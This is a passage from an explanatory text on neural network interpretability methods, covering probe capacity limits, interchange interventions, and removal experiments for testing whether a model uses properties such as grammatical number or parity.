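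Limits on capacity therefore matter as much for causal tests as for probes, and the same remedies apply. A researcher can plot interchange intervention accuracy against the mapping's complexity for the trained network and a copy with random weights. If the trained network reaches high accuracy with much simpler mappings than the copy needs, that is better evidence than a high score from one mapping. Sutter and colleagues note that Arora and colleagues (2024) had already used control tasks, the basis of selectivity, to check causal methods.

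Testing on new items also helps. When Sutter and colleagues used different names in the training and test sentences, the non-linear mapping failed on the test set, so its earlier success had depended on the particular names it was trained on. A mapping that had found how the network tracks the two people should have worked for any names.

### The experiment to add to a frontier

A removal experiment at the same layer is the most natural addition to a frontier for testing whether the model uses the information, because it can reuse the probes. Suppose a frontier shows that a simple probe can tell whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, and the researcher wants to know whether the model uses that information to choose between *is* and *are*.

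1. Remove the directions that linear probes find, one after another, until a newly trained linear probe is at chance on held-out sentences.
2. Redraw the whole frontier on the altered vectors. If probes with hidden layers can still predict the number, the removal was only linear, and the claim has to be limited accordingly.
3. Run the rest of the model and measure how often it picks the right verb form.
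4. Remove random subspaces of the same dimension and measure the same thing.
5. Measure something that should not depend on grammatical number, such as the model's accuracy on prepositions, to see whether the removal has simply damaged the model.

The second step matters because no known method hides a property from every possible probe. Jiang cites Ravfogel and colleagues (2022), who blocked one type of non-linear probe and found that this did not block another. The researcher also has to make the change before the point where the model would use the property, and the bracket study may not have done so.

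If the model loses accuracy on verbs and little else, and removing random directions does not reduce accuracy, the researcher can say that the model needs the removed directions at that layer to choose the verb. Jiang points out that this still does not locate the computation, since a model can get a property from directions that only partly overlap with those the probes found. To show that the model stores number as a variable and uses it, the researcher needs an interchange experiment with a mapping of limited capacity. Swapping the number from a singular sentence into a plural one should then change *are* to *is*.

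### When every probe fails

A frontier can also stay at the level of the baselines no matter how complex the probes become. This shows that the probes could not extract the property with the labels and training they had. Like a low plateau, it does not show that the property is absent. For example, the past-tense probes on Mistral scored zero on answers that the model's own output layer could decode.

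Such a failure also does not show that the model ignores the property. In one of Jiang's runs, on a four-layer Mamba network trained on parity, removing 23 directions at the last layer reduced a new linear probe to 51.4% accuracy, where chance is 50%. The network still solved the task as well as before. Since no layers followed, the output stage must have been reading parity from something that the linear probe missed.

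When probes fail to find a property at one layer, the failure is more informative if the same probes succeed elsewhere. The researcher can train them, with the same number of labels, on another layer or on vectors with the property added. If they fail there too, the experiment was too weak to find anything. If they succeed, the property is at least much harder to extract at the original layer. To argue that the model does not use the property, the researcher still has to change it inside the model, confirm that the change worked, and find that the output stays the same.
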